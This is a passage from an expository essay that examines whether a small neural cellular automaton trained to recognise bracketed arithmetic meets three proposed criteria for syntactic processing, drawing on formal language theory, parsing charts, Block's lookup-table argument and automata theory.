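# When does a neural network process syntax? Local interaction, three proposed criteria and the evidence

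## Grammars, parsing charts and networks of local cells

Syntax is the arrangement of words or symbols into phrases, and of phrases into larger phrases. A reader treats "the old man" as a unit before connecting it with a verb, and treats "3 × 4" in "2 + 3 × 4" as a unit before adding. Linguists and computer scientists describe this structure with rules and trees, and they have algorithms that recover the trees from the strings. Neural networks contain no such explicit rules or trees, yet large language models write grammatical prose. It is therefore unclear what a system must do or contain to count as processing syntax.

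In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), Zichao Wei of Saarland University trained a network with only 18,658 parameters (adjustable numbers) to tell legal arithmetic expressions from illegal ones. The network is a grid of cells, and each cell's next state depends only on nearby cells. According to Wei, the network meets three criteria for syntactic processing: it handles a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, it responds in an orderly way to strings unlike those in its training, and its internal states correspond to grammatical structure. Wei's evidence is the network's accuracy on strings much longer than its training strings, and a resemblance between its grid and a standard parsing chart. Finite-state machines, grammars and charts all come from formal language theory.

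### Languages, grammars and finite-state machines

Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, give the theory's standard definitions. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a language is any set of such strings, regardless of meaning. A small language can be listed in full, but English is infinite, since putting "Mary thinks that" in front of any sentence makes a new, longer one. An infinite language needs a grammar, a finite set of rules that determines which strings belong to it. The membership task for a language is to decide whether any given string belongs to it.

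Finite-state machines are the simplest devices for this task. Such a machine has a fixed number of states, reads the string one symbol at a time, and moves to a new state based on its current state and the symbol it has just read. If it ends in an accepting state, it accepts the string. These machines recognise the regular languages, which include arithmetic without brackets. An example is id + id × id, where "id" (for "identifier") stands for any number or variable. A machine for such expressions needs only three states, however long the expression is: one in which an id must come next, one in which an operator must come next, and a dead end for strings that are already invalid.

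Once arithmetic expressions can contain brackets, no finite-state machine can recognise them. *Inexpressibility of Matched Parentheses*, a course page from the University of Bristol, gives the proof for a simpler case, strings of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing ones. Suppose that a machine with k states recognised exactly these strings, and that it reads k opening brackets followed by k closing ones. Counting the state it starts in, the machine occupies k + 1 states in succession while it reads the opening brackets. It has only k, so it must occupy one of them twice, and the brackets it read in between form a loop. If another copy of those brackets is added next to them, the machine goes round the loop once more and ends in the same accepting state. It therefore accepts a string with more opening brackets than closing ones, which contradicts the assumption, whatever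 the value of k. The same argument works for bracketed arithmetic if an id is placed between the opening and closing brackets.

The proof works only if nesting is unlimited. If brackets can nest at most d levels deep, a machine can recognise the language with a separate pair of states for each level from 0 to d, 2(d + 1) in all, plus the dead end. Any finite set of strings is also regular. Fitch and Friederici point out that all proofs of this kind rely on languages being infinite, although every speaker has a finite memory and a finite life. They keep the idealisation because it simplifies descriptions and because a theorist can add a memory limit afterwards.

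Context-free grammars are the usual tool for unlimited nesting. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, define one as a set of terminals (symbols that appear in finished strings), a set of non-terminals (symbols for categories of phrase), a set of rules and a start symbol. Each rule rewrites one category as a sequence of symbols regardless of what surrounds that category, which is why the grammar is called "context-free". The corresponding machine is a finite-state machine with a stack, a memory in which only the most recently added item can be retrieved, which Fitch and Friederici compare to the trays in a cafeteria. Every regular language is also context-free, but not the other way round. According to Fitch and Friederici, most researchers now think that human languages seem to need slightly more than context-free power.

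Wei's grammar for arithmetic is context-free. It has three categories, E for expression, T for term and F for factor, and E is the start symbol:

```
E → E + T   or   T
T → T × F   or   F
F → ( E )   or   id
```

The derivation of id + id × id starts by rewriting E as E + T. The left-hand E becomes T, then F, then id. The remaining T becomes T × F, and each of these symbols then becomes an id. The last line of the grammar allows nesting, because an E in brackets counts as a factor and can itself contain bracketed factors. Every legal expression has an odd number of tokens, since operators fall between operands and brackets come in pairs.

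### The same strings with different trees

The steps of a derivation form a parse tree. *Precedence and Associativity*, a page of lecture notes from East Carolina University, uses the same grammar with n in place of id and shows the only tree the grammar allows for n + n * n. The tree divides the expression into n, a plus sign, and a T that covers n * n, so multiplication is done first.

But other grammars produce the same strings. A tutorial from Rhodes University, *Computer Science 301* (2014), makes the point by exchanging the two operators. With addition, multiplication and brackets, the exchanged version reads:

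```
E → E × T   or   T
T → T + F   or   F
F → ( E )   or   id
```

The two grammars generate exactly the same strings, because under both an expression is a chain of factors with either operator allowed between neighbouring factors. The trees differ because the exchanged grammar groups id + id first. For example, 2 + 3 × 4 evaluates to 14 under the usual grammar and 20 under the exchanged one.

Jurafsky and Martin call two grammars weakly equivalent if they generate the same strings but assign them different structures, and strongly equivalent if the structures also match, apart from the names of the categories. *Ambiguity*, from the same East Carolina notes, shows that a looser grammar, with the rules E → E + E and E → E * E, allows both trees for the same string. All of these grammars generate the same set of strings. For Fitch and Friederici, the ability to match a set of strings is therefore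 "of quite limited interest" compared with the ability to recover the phrase structure behind them, on which the meaning of a sentence depends.

### Filling in a chart by hand

The CKY algorithm (after Cocke, Kasami and Younger) finds the structures that a grammar allows for a string. It fills in a table with one cell for every span, or continuous stretch of the string, and enters in each cell all the categories that can produce that span. The algorithm needs rules in Chomsky normal form, in which each rule yields either two categories or one terminal. Jurafsky and Martin show how to convert a longer rule such as A → B C D into A → B X and X → C D, where X is a new category. After conversion, the arithmetic grammar has, by Wei's count, 11 non-terminals and 9 rules that yield two categories.

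With the tokens of id + id × id numbered from 0 to 4, cell (i, j) stands for the span from token i to token j inclusive. Jurafsky and Martin number the gaps between the words instead, so their cell for the whole string would be [0, 5] where Wei's is (0, 4). A single id is an F by the last rule, so it is also a T and an E. The operators belong to none of the three categories, and neither does any span of two tokens.

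Three spans have three tokens. The span (0, 2), "id + id", is an E because it consists of an E, a plus sign and a T. It is not a T, because the rules allow a plus sign in a T only inside brackets. The span (2, 4), "id × id", consists of a T, a multiplication sign and an F, so it is a T and therefore also an E. The span (1, 3), "+ id ×", is not an E, T or F, and neither are the two spans of four tokens.

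That leaves the whole string. If one splits it at the plus sign, (0, 0) is an E and (2, 4) is a T, so the whole is an E and the string is legal. Splitting it at the multiplication sign would require (0, 2) to be a T, and it is not. The finished chart, without the helper categories, looks like this:

| From ↓ to → | 0: id | 1: + | 2: id | 3: × | 4: id |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: id | E, T, F | – | E | – | E |
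| 1: + | | – | – | – | – |
| 2: id | | | E, T, F | – | E, T |
| 3: × | | | | – | – |
| 4: id | | | | | E, T, F |

Six spans are an E: the three single ids, (0, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 4). Four spans are a T: the three single ids and (2, 4).

Unlike a parse tree, a chart records every span that could be an E, even if that E is not used in the final analysis. Of the six E spans, only (0, 0) and (0, 4) are E's in the parse tree. The E marks can also be interpreted without a tree, as the spans that would be legal expressions on their own. Weakly equivalent grammars with E as their start symbol must therefore agree on every E mark. For this string, the exchanged grammar gives the same six E's, and the only difference is that the T mark at (2, 4) moves to (0, 2).

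CKY is not a local procedure, because filling the cell for a long span means trying every point where the span could be split in two and looking up both parts, which may be far away along the same row and column. For a string of 100 tokens, the top cell has 99 split points to try. The cells for the parts must also be filled before the cell for the whole. Jurafsky and Martin ensure this by working column by column, from the bottom of each column up, while Wei describes an order that goes from short spans to long ones. In both cases the order is set from outside the chart, though one can also build arrays of local cells that fill such charts.

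### Cellular automata with a learned rule

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all repeatedly apply the same rule, in which a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its near neighbours. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which became popular in 1970. Its cells are alive or dead, and its rule consists of a few conditions. For example, a live cell with more than three live neighbours dies. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) describes an experiment from the 1990s that is closer to the membership task. Melanie Mitchell, Jim Crutchfield and Peter Hraber used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, to find rules that would make the whole grid settle on the state most cells started in. No cell had access to a count of the whole grid. Under the rules the search found, regions of live and dead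 cells grew or shrank until one kind had taken over.

In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev and three colleagues replaced the hand-written rule with a small neural network. Each cell holds 16 continuous numbers instead of a single "alive" or "dead" state, and one network of about 8,000 parameters computes every cell's update from a patch of 3 by 3 cells. Because the numbers vary smoothly, the researchers could train the rule by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. They ran the automaton for 64 to 96 steps from a single seed cell, compared the result with a target picture, adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeated the process. The training thus searches for a local rule that produces the target picture.

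Wei takes up this kind of automaton because of a view of emergence as "global order growing spontaneously from local interaction". Four conditions make the idea testable. Local connectivity means that each position's state depends only on a neighbourhood whose size stays fixed however large the system is. Rule sharing means that all positions use the same update rule. No external coordination means that no outside algorithm decides the order of updates and that there is no global synchronisation across neighbourhoods. Simultaneous evolution means that all positions update in parallel at each discrete time step. CKY fails these conditions because of its schedule, and the attention mechanism of today's language models fails them because it connects every position directly with distant ones. Wei also distinguishes an automaton from an ordinary deep convolutional network, whose number of layers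 fixes the number of rounds of exchange in advance.

The last two conditions are in some tension, because Wei requires simultaneous steps but forbids global synchronisation. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* treats simultaneous updating as a sign of a global clock, which one would not expect in a self-organising system, so its cells update at random, each with a probability of one half per step. Wei's two conditions are compatible only if "synchronisation" means passing information between distant cells rather than sharing a clock, which is the natural reading.

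Usage differs on other points too. In *TextNCA*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) define a neural cellular automaton by its local perception, its repeated use of shared weights, and a gated update that blends a cell's old state with the new one. Their model predicts text with one row of cells, one for each token. It runs in three stages, which have different rules and use windows of 8, 32 and 128 tokens. Wei's network has no gate and only one rule, and it arranges its cells differently.

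### A grid with a cell for every pair of tokens

For a string of L tokens the network is an L by L grid. Cell (i, j) belongs to token i and token j, and in the upper right half of the grid it stands for the span between them, so the layout is that of a CKY chart with the lower half present as well. Each cell holds two numbers, which start at zero. At every step, every cell computes new ones by the same formula:

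```
new h(i,j) = σ( Wh · relu( W2 · relu( W1 · [ e(i) ; e(j) ; Ws · h(i,j) ] ) ) )
```

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The cell's current state, h(i, j), consists of two numbers, which Ws expands into 16. The embeddings e(i) and e(j) are lists of 16 numbers that the network learns for each type of token, one for the token of the cell's row and one for the token of its column. The semicolons join the three lists into one of 48 numbers. W1 is a convolution, which forms weighted sums over the lists of the cell and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. The function relu turns negative results into zero; without it, the successive weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. W2 is a second 3-by-3 convolution, applied to the output of the first. Wh then combines the resulting numbers at the cell into two, and the logistic function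 σ maps both into the range from 0 to 1. These two numbers replace the old state, whereas the rule in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* adds a correction to it.

The parameter count comes to exactly 18,658 if W1 produces 32 numbers per cell, W2 produces 16, and there are six embeddings, one for each of the five token types and one for empty space. The two convolutions would then account for 99% of the total. The same calculation with embeddings of 4 numbers gives 1,210, the size of the smallest version that Wei trained.

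Wei gives the neighbourhood as 3 by 3, but the formula applies two convolutions in a row, so a cell's next state depends on a 5 by 5 patch. The condition of local connectivity holds either way, because the size of the patch stays fixed as the string grows.

At every step, token i goes to all the cells in row i and column i, however long these are. Every cell therefore receives the identities of two tokens that may be hundreds of places apart, although it never receives the state of a distant cell. The design thus supplies the pairing of tokens, on which a parsing chart also depends, and the network only has to learn how to use the pairs.

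The network gets very little guidance for this. Only the first of the two numbers in the upper right corner, cell (0, L−1), has a target, which is 1 if the string is legal and 0 if it is not. For a string of 11 tokens, 241 of the grid's 242 numbers have no target. In a single step the corner can draw only on the first three and last three tokens, so information about the middle has to travel across the grid. The sixth token cannot affect the corner until the third step, by which point every token can.

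The training strings have at most 12 tokens, and half of them are legal. Wei generated them afresh during training, in batches of 64, and reports that the network settles within about 2,000 adjustments, or roughly 128,000 strings. The number of update steps varies at random for each string, between 3 and 24 for the longest, so that the rule must produce the right answer after both short and long runs. Once trained, the network runs until every number on the grid changes by less than 0.01, for at most 50 steps or L steps, whichever is greater.

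A finite-state machine could do the whole training task. The longest legal string within the limit has 11 tokens, so brackets nest at most five levels deep, and 12 states plus a dead-end state are enough to label every string correctly. Performance within the training range therefore cannot distinguish the network from such a machine. The grid differs from one in principle because its size and total memory grow with the string, though each cell holds at most two numbers.

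For comparison, Wei trained the same design on five other languages. Three are context-free: matched brackets of one kind (Dyck-1), matched brackets of two kinds (Dyck-2), and a miniature language with subject-verb agreement. The other two are regular and serve as controls. One consists of strings made only of a's, and the other of strings with any number of a's followed by any number of b's.

### Three criteria for syntactic processing

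Wei counts a system as processing syntax only if it meets three criteria together. One of these, expressive power, requires the system to handle correctly at least one phenomenon that only a context-free grammar can express, and to go clearly beyond what any finite-state machine can do. This excludes devices such as the machine with 12 states and a dead end. Wei's examples are bracket matching and operator precedence, but only unlimited bracket matching makes the set of strings non-regular. Precedence affects only the trees, as the exchanged grammar shows, and a membership task does not test trees.

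Systematic productivity requires a system to respond in a structured way to strings outside the range of its training data, both legal and illegal. Its responses must not be arbitrary or depend on surface statistics. The criterion is meant to rule out lookup tables and shallow template matching. Wei traces the idea to Wilhelm von Humboldt, who described language as making infinite use of finite means. Read literally, the criterion does not require the responses to be correct, so a system whose errors followed a regular pattern based on the structure of the string might still meet it.

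Expressive power and systematic productivity concern behaviour, while the remaining criterion, internal organisation, concerns how that behaviour arises. It requires the internal states to spontaneously form an organisation "quantitatively aligned with grammatical structure". This excludes black boxes that give correct answers without any internal structure, as well as systems whose internal order is unrelated to grammar. Wei regards this criterion as the most important of the three and the hardest to satisfy. It is also the least definite, since it sets no minimum degree of alignment and does not specify which of several weakly equivalent grammars should supply the structure.

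The omission of symbols, rules and parse trees from the criteria is deliberate. Wei argues that if syntax emerges in a physical system, it will almost certainly not take the form of discrete categories and derivations, and that a definition requiring them would exclude every other kind of answer in advance. The definition is also meant to be neutral between schools of linguistics, including those that describe sentences as nested phrases and those that describe them as links between words.

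The criteria also do not require perfect classification, because Wei argues that people would fail such a test. People misread garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which invite a wrong analysis until the last word. They also lose track when clauses are nested three or more levels deep, and they disagree about borderline cases. No one concludes from this that people lack syntax, so by this definition a network's mistakes on some deeply nested strings would not be enough to show that it lacks syntax either.

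## Is correct output enough? The arguments

Wei argues for looking inside a system because the essence of syntax is "processing of structure, not merely reacting to structured inputs". On this view, a black box with both expressive power and systematic productivity still does not count as processing syntax.

On its own, this is a stipulation. Wei offers no further argument against the view that sorting legal strings from illegal ones, reliably and at any length, is itself processing structure, and anyone who holds that view will reject the stipulation. A working definition can be stipulated, but this one is worth adopting only if a system could pass every behavioural test and still have nothing inside that counts as syntax. The best-known example of such a system comes from a debate about intelligence.

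### A machine with a stored answer for everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He was arguing against behaviourists, who identify intelligence with what a system does or can do. They usually start from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

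Block first improves the test on the behaviourist's behalf. Judges can be too strict with a machine whose style is odd, or too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, impressed his secretary so much that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms. He also speaks of a capacity to reply sensibly instead of a disposition, since a paralysed person, or one feigning stupidity, may be intelligent without being disposed to show it. He calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception, which defines intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes.

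He then describes a machine that has this capacity. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, and in some of these one party's replies are sensible throughout. A very large team could in principle list all the conversations of this kind, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and record them on tape. When the user types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the user replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the hour.

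Under the neo-Turing Test conception, this machine is intelligent. Block thinks that anyone who knows how it works will see that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. If he is right, the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and how the machine produces its replies also matters.

Wei's requirement is stronger than Block's argument supports. Block rules out one kind of processing, but he does not require all intelligent systems to share some other kind, and he doubts that they do. He also imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work on different engineering principles, and he considers it chauvinism to deny them intelligence. Wei specifies what a system's internal states must correspond to. A Martian parser with perfect judgement would fail this requirement if its states matched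 nothing in the grammar, although nothing in Block's argument counts against such a parser.

### Objections to the machine

One objection Block considers is the same as the one to Wei's sentence, that he is merely giving a word a new meaning. He answers with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. We can see that his play is no evidence of intelligence without redefining the word, so the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances. Block adds that the table machine would be no more intelligent if its tapes had come into being by a cosmic accident and nobody had written the replies, because its processing would still be too elementary. He admits that he cannot say what richer processing would consist of, but points out that we don't need a better definition of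 life to refute one that counts paper clips as alive.

Another objection is that the machine is impossibly large. Block uses a figure of 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about a concept, so a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

The objection that matters most for syntax is that the table works only for conversations up to a fixed length. Block first answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. But linguists such as Noam Chomsky say that people can understand sentences of any length, if one sets aside memory, boredom and death. With the same allowances, people could presumably keep up a conversation of any length, and the table could not. Block "cheerfully" concedes this, but he thinks it does not help the behaviourist,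 because stating the allowances requires treating memory, motivation and language as separate mechanisms in the mind, which behaviourism does not allow.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but disagrees about why. He thinks its linguistic behaviour is at fault, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. He sides with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that as far as psychology is concerned there may be chaos inside. Whether this argument works for conversation depends on whether every important difference between the table and a person would show up in what they said or did. Behaviourists can point to at least one such difference, because Block concedes that the table covers only conversations of limited length, and an observer could see it run out.

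McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table is unintelligent at all. His reply is a functionalist one: it ties mental states to the roles they play in a system, whatever the system consists of. Suppose that a computer program models Aunt Bertha well enough to be as intelligent as she is. In an hour it can pass through only a finite number of states. A programmer could rewrite it with the kind of transformation that compilers use for speed, such as writing out the rounds of a loop one after another, and could continue until only a table of replies remained. Since no step changes what the program does, McDermott argues that one should credit the table with whatever mental states one credited to the original. (He excludes a table written by people, as in Block's story, because it would only relay their thoughts after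 a delay.)

But many small steps can together remove something that no single step removes. The original program works out its replies during the conversation, and the rewriting moves all of that work to before the conversation starts. McDermott concludes only that one cannot dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand, and he seems right.

### A table of expressions

One can build such a table for syntax. The arithmetic grammar generates only 1,160 legal expressions of up to 12 tokens, the limit in Wei's training: 1 of one token, 3 of three, 11 of five, 45 of seven, 197 of nine and 903 of eleven. A program that stores this list and answers "no" to everything else makes no mistakes in that range. It has no categories or spans, and it treats a bracket like any other symbol. One could even produce the list in McDermott's manner, by running the CKY algorithm on every string of up to 12 tokens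 and keeping the legal ones, so that all the parsing would happen before anyone used the table.

This gives Wei's sentence some of the support it lacked, because here a program clearly gives correct answers without processing structure. However, we can discover this without looking inside the program. It rejects seven ids joined by plus signs, which is a legal expression of 13 tokens. The language has strings longer than any entry in a finite table, so systematic productivity already excludes all such tables if it extends to strings of any length. Ben-Yami's diagnosis is therefore correct for the table of expressions, even if it is wrong for Aunt Bertha.

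Nobody can test strings of every length, so it matters how much a finite test can show. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a short test would expose any physical version of it. The first part of his argument infers a general capacity from a sample. Here, a system has the capacity if it responds correctly to at least half of all possible inputs. If it lacks the capacity, the probability that it gets more than three quarters of k randomly chosen inputs right is below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

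The other part of the argument is that a system that had memorised its answers would need to store one for every input it could handle, including those the tester did not choose. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Shieber puts a generous upper limit of 10^200 bits on what the accessible universe could store. If each character of English carries about one bit of information, a table of answers would exceed this limit for inputs of about 670 characters, which is less than a minute of speech.

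The same calculation works for arithmetic. A flat expression of 999 tokens has 499 operators, each either + or ×, so there are 2^499 such expressions, or about 10^150. That exceeds Shieber's tighter estimate of the universe's storage, 10^120 bits. A system that correctly judges a random sample of these expressions, along with slightly different illegal strings, is therefore not looking them up. But it could still be the three-state machine for flat arithmetic, which also judges them all correctly. Shieber's argument excludes memorisation but not the many other ways to succeed without parsing.

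The guarantee also covers only the set of strings that the tester samples from. No sampling method can give every string in an infinite set the same chance of being drawn, so in practice the tester must choose a maximum length or favour shorter strings.

### What correct behaviour requires inside

Correct behaviour puts some constraints on a system's internal states. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the basic result in the late 1950s. The language of n a's followed by n b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on) illustrates it well.

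Suppose a recogniser reads its input from left to right and has so far read aa. If bb comes next and the string ends, the string is legal. If the recogniser had read aaa instead, the same bb would leave the string one b short. If it were in the same internal state after aa as after aaa, it would treat everything that followed in the same way, and would give aabb and aaabb the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of them. A correct recogniser must therefore be in different states after aa and aaa. The same reasoning applies to any two different numbers of a's.

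Other beginnings need no separate states:

| Beginning | What can follow to complete a legal string |
|---|---|
| aa | bb, abbb, aabbbb, … |
| aaa | bbb, abbbb, aabbbbb, … |
| aab | b |
| aaabb | b |
| ba | nothing |

After both aab and aaabb, exactly one more b completes the string. The recogniser can therefore discard the number of a's and store only the number of b's still missing.

Two beginnings are equivalent if exactly the same continuations complete both. A correct left-to-right recogniser must be in different states after beginnings that are not equivalent. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when its beginnings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest deterministic finite-state machine for the language has one state per class. Flat arithmetic has three classes, one for each state of its machine, and the language of a's and b's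 has infinitely many.

This result helps the behaviourist more than it may seem to. If a system's behaviour is correct for every string, we can derive facts about its internals from that behaviour alone. A left-to-right recogniser that never makes a mistake must have some internal structure.

But the required distinctions carry far less information than a parse tree. For arithmetic with brackets, a recogniser has to track how many brackets are open and whether an operand must come next. It can do this with a counter that starts at zero and a switch that starts at "operand due". An id is allowed only when an operand is due, and turns the switch to "operator due". An operator is allowed only when one is due, and turns the switch back to "operand due". An opening bracket is allowed when an operand is due, and adds one to the counter. A closing bracket is allowed when an operator is due and the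 counter is above zero, and subtracts one. The string is legal if the counter ends at zero and the switch ends at "operator due". In ( id + id ) × id, for example, the counter rises to 1 at the first token and returns to 0 at the closing bracket, and the switch ends at "operator due".

This device never has to tell addition from multiplication. The beginnings "( id + id" and "( id × id" allow the same continuations, so they can share a state. The device therefore works equally well for the usual grammar and for the exchanged grammar that puts addition first. For id + id × id, it must register that the string could legally end after its first, third or fifth token, corresponding to the three E marks in the top row of the chart. It does not have to register that the last three tokens would form an expression of their own, or make any of the T marks.

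Languages differ in how much a recogniser has to remember. With two kinds of bracket, counting the open brackets is not enough, because ([ must be closed with ]) and [( with )]. The recogniser has to remember the kind of every open bracket, in order, which is the same information a stack would hold. At ten levels of nesting, it has to distinguish 2^10, or 1,024, different beginnings.

None of this applies directly to Wei's grid. The argument assumes that at some point the recogniser has read only the beginning of the string, so its current state must contain everything it will need. The grid receives all the tokens at every step, and its memory consists of many cells. Still, the corner cell that gives the output depends on other cells for information about the middle of a long string, so if changing a token there makes the string illegal, some of those cells must have different states in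 the two cases. Determining which cells these are, and whether they mark anything like phrases, would require a separate argument about how much information can pass between regions of the grid in a given number of steps.

### What internal organisation could still exclude

Any left-to-right recogniser that is correct for all bracketed arithmetic must have states that vary with the nesting. A lookup table fails on strings that are too long, and a finite-state machine fails on strings that are nested too deeply. Among correct recognisers of this kind, there are therefore no structureless black boxes for this criterion to exclude.

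The counter is a more useful test of the criterion. If it can count without limit, it has full expressive power and productivity for this language. Its count also equals the depth of nesting at every token, which is a property of the parse tree. The counter therefore passes if "aligned with grammatical structure" means that some internal quantity tracks a property of the tree, but fails if it means that the system groups tokens into phrases, as a chart does. Wei's definition does not specify which meaning applies, and the difference matters because only grouping corresponds to what linguists usually mean by syntax.

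A system might also keep the right distinctions in a form that is hard to detect. For example, a counter could store each number as an arbitrary pattern of zeros and ones, so that the patterns for 4 and 5 are no more alike than those for 4 and 90. It would behave exactly like an ordinary counter and distinguish the same cases, but a simple correlation between its states and the depth of nesting could be close to zero. It would be strange to say that the scrambling had removed its ability to process syntax. The example also shows how two networks could agree on every output but differ internally. W. V. Quine raised a related problem for linguistics, that different grammars can fit the same behaviour.

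### Part of the definition, or evidence?

The demand for internal organisation has two readings. On the constitutive reading, internal organisation is part of what syntactic processing is, so a system without it does not process syntax, however well it performs. On the evidential reading, internal organisation is a sign that a system's success will continue and does not depend on a lucky choice of test strings. The readings differ on a system proved correct for every string but whose states match nothing in the grammar. The proof makes internal organisation unnecessary on the evidential reading, but on the constitutive reading the system still does not process syntax.

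Wei's wording favours the constitutive reading, since a black box "does not count" whatever its record. Wei also wants correct answers to pass through the internal organisation, so a pattern that merely accompanied them would not be enough. This is awkward because Wei takes it as obvious that people command syntax, yet acknowledges that the criterion is hard to check in biological systems. People's confidence in one another's syntax must then come from something else, most plausibly how they speak and understand.

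A comparison of Shieber's strengthens the behaviourist's position. A schoolboy can fake a cold, because a cold is a hidden cause of symptoms that can also occur without it. He cannot fake fluency in Italian by speaking it perfectly for an hour, because speaking like that is what fluency is. Shieber uses the comparison to explain how defenders of Turing's test think about intelligence, but it is arguably more convincing for syntax, which is a large part of fluency. A defender of Wei could correctly reply that a person who had memorised an hour of Italian would not be fluent, but an unexpected question would expose that person without anyone having to look inside their head.

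Two papers from 2026 argue against relying on output, and their best points support the evidential reading. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) notes that many mechanisms can produce the same output. One system may solve a problem by breaking it into parts, while another matches it to an example from training. According to Konigsberg, the first system has a capacity that generalises, but the second system's matching may not generalise. Konigsberg concludes that behaviour is necessary but not sufficient evidence of reasoning or understanding, and that better tests of the same type could not change this even in principle.

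That last step goes too far. Konigsberg's own example is a 2023 experiment in which researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the scores of language models such as GPT-3.5 fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg rightly treats this as evidence about process, but the researchers obtained it by collecting more answers. If two mechanisms behave differently on some input, a test with that input can distinguish them. No such test can distinguish mechanisms that agree on every possible input, but those mechanisms also generalise equally well, so someone who cares only about future success has no reason to prefer one.

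Behaviour also includes more than right and wrong answers. Konigsberg recalls a 1971 study in which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Response times rose linearly with the angle between the two views, as if people were turning the object in their minds at a steady speed. Researchers who recorded only whether the answers were correct would not have found this pattern.

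In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise what they call the ascription fallacy, concluding from a system's human-level performance that it works as humans do. Their target is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments and proposed as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models, given only a description of the task and no such training, fitted human choices almost as well as Centaur did in a standard experiment on learning from rewards. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The criticism does not apply directly to Wei, because he does not claim that the grid works like a human mind.

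Da Pelo and colleagues do not regard structural similarity as sufficient for cognition either. They note that a model's states may resemble brain activity simply because the model and the brain respond to the same task. This warning about internal evidence is more relevant to Wei, because a grid and a parsing chart that both represent pairs of tokens from the same string could resemble each other for a similar reason.

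Looking inside a device is most clearly useful for strings that nobody has tested. If the counter for bracketed arithmetic can count only to 1,000, it will pass every test with up to 1,000 levels of nesting and fail at 1,001. Correct answers on shallower strings won't reveal this limit, but anyone who reads the program will see it. But this benefit depends on understanding how the device works at any depth. Measuring how closely it resembles a chart on short strings would not provide that understanding, because those strings are also only a sample.

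## Proofs about what locally interacting cells can recognise

If cells that exchange information only with their neighbours could not recognise context-free languages, training could not teach Wei's grid to do so. Wei regards the question of whether they can as trivial because cellular automata are Turing-complete, meaning that with a suitable rule they can carry out any computation a computer can. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that even a single row of two-state cells can be Turing-complete.

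But Turing completeness tells us little about what Wei's grid can recognise, because it assumes unlimited cells and time, and the length of the string limits both there. Since about 1970, researchers have proved more precise results in which the number of cells and steps depends on the length of the string, some of them for grids very similar to Wei's.

### A single row of cells

In *Cellular Automata (CA) Papers*, Alvy Ray Smith summarises his 1970 proof that a row of finite-state cells, one for each symbol of the input, is equivalent to a linear-bounded automaton, a Turing machine that can write only on the stretch of tape its input occupies. *Atomic Gliders and CA as Language Generators (Extended Version)* (2025) credits this result with placing cellular automata in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the machines needed to recognise them. Linear-bounded automata can recognise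 every context-free language and many others, so one row of cells has enough memory for these languages. It might need a very long time, though, since n cells with m states each can pass through up to m^n configurations before repeating one.

Real time is the shortest time in which a cellular automaton could give a correct answer, which is the number of steps that information from every symbol needs to reach the output cell. In 1972 Smith proved that a row of cells can recognise any context-free language in real time if the cells are nondeterministic. Such a cell may have several permitted next states, and the row accepts a string if any sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Wei's cells are deterministic, so this proof does not cover them.

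Smith left the deterministic case open, and it was still open when Grente and Grandjean took up a more general version of it in *Conjunctive grammars, cellular automata and logic* (2021). A positive answer would also give ordinary computers a faster method than CKY, which takes time proportional to n³. A computer can simulate n cells for n steps with about n² updates, so it could recognise any context-free language in time proportional to n². Grente and Grandjean did prove that a two-dimensional automaton can recognise every context-free language in real time, even if information can move in only one direction along each axis.

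### A triangle in which each cell has two inputs

A trellis automaton is a triangle of cells built over a string. Each cell in the bottom row holds one token, each higher cell combines the states of the two cells below it, and the state of the top cell determines whether the string is accepted. The cell for the span from token i to token j therefore receives the states for (i, j−1), the span without its last token, and (i+1, j), the span without its first. The triangle has the same layout as a parsing chart but far fewer connections.

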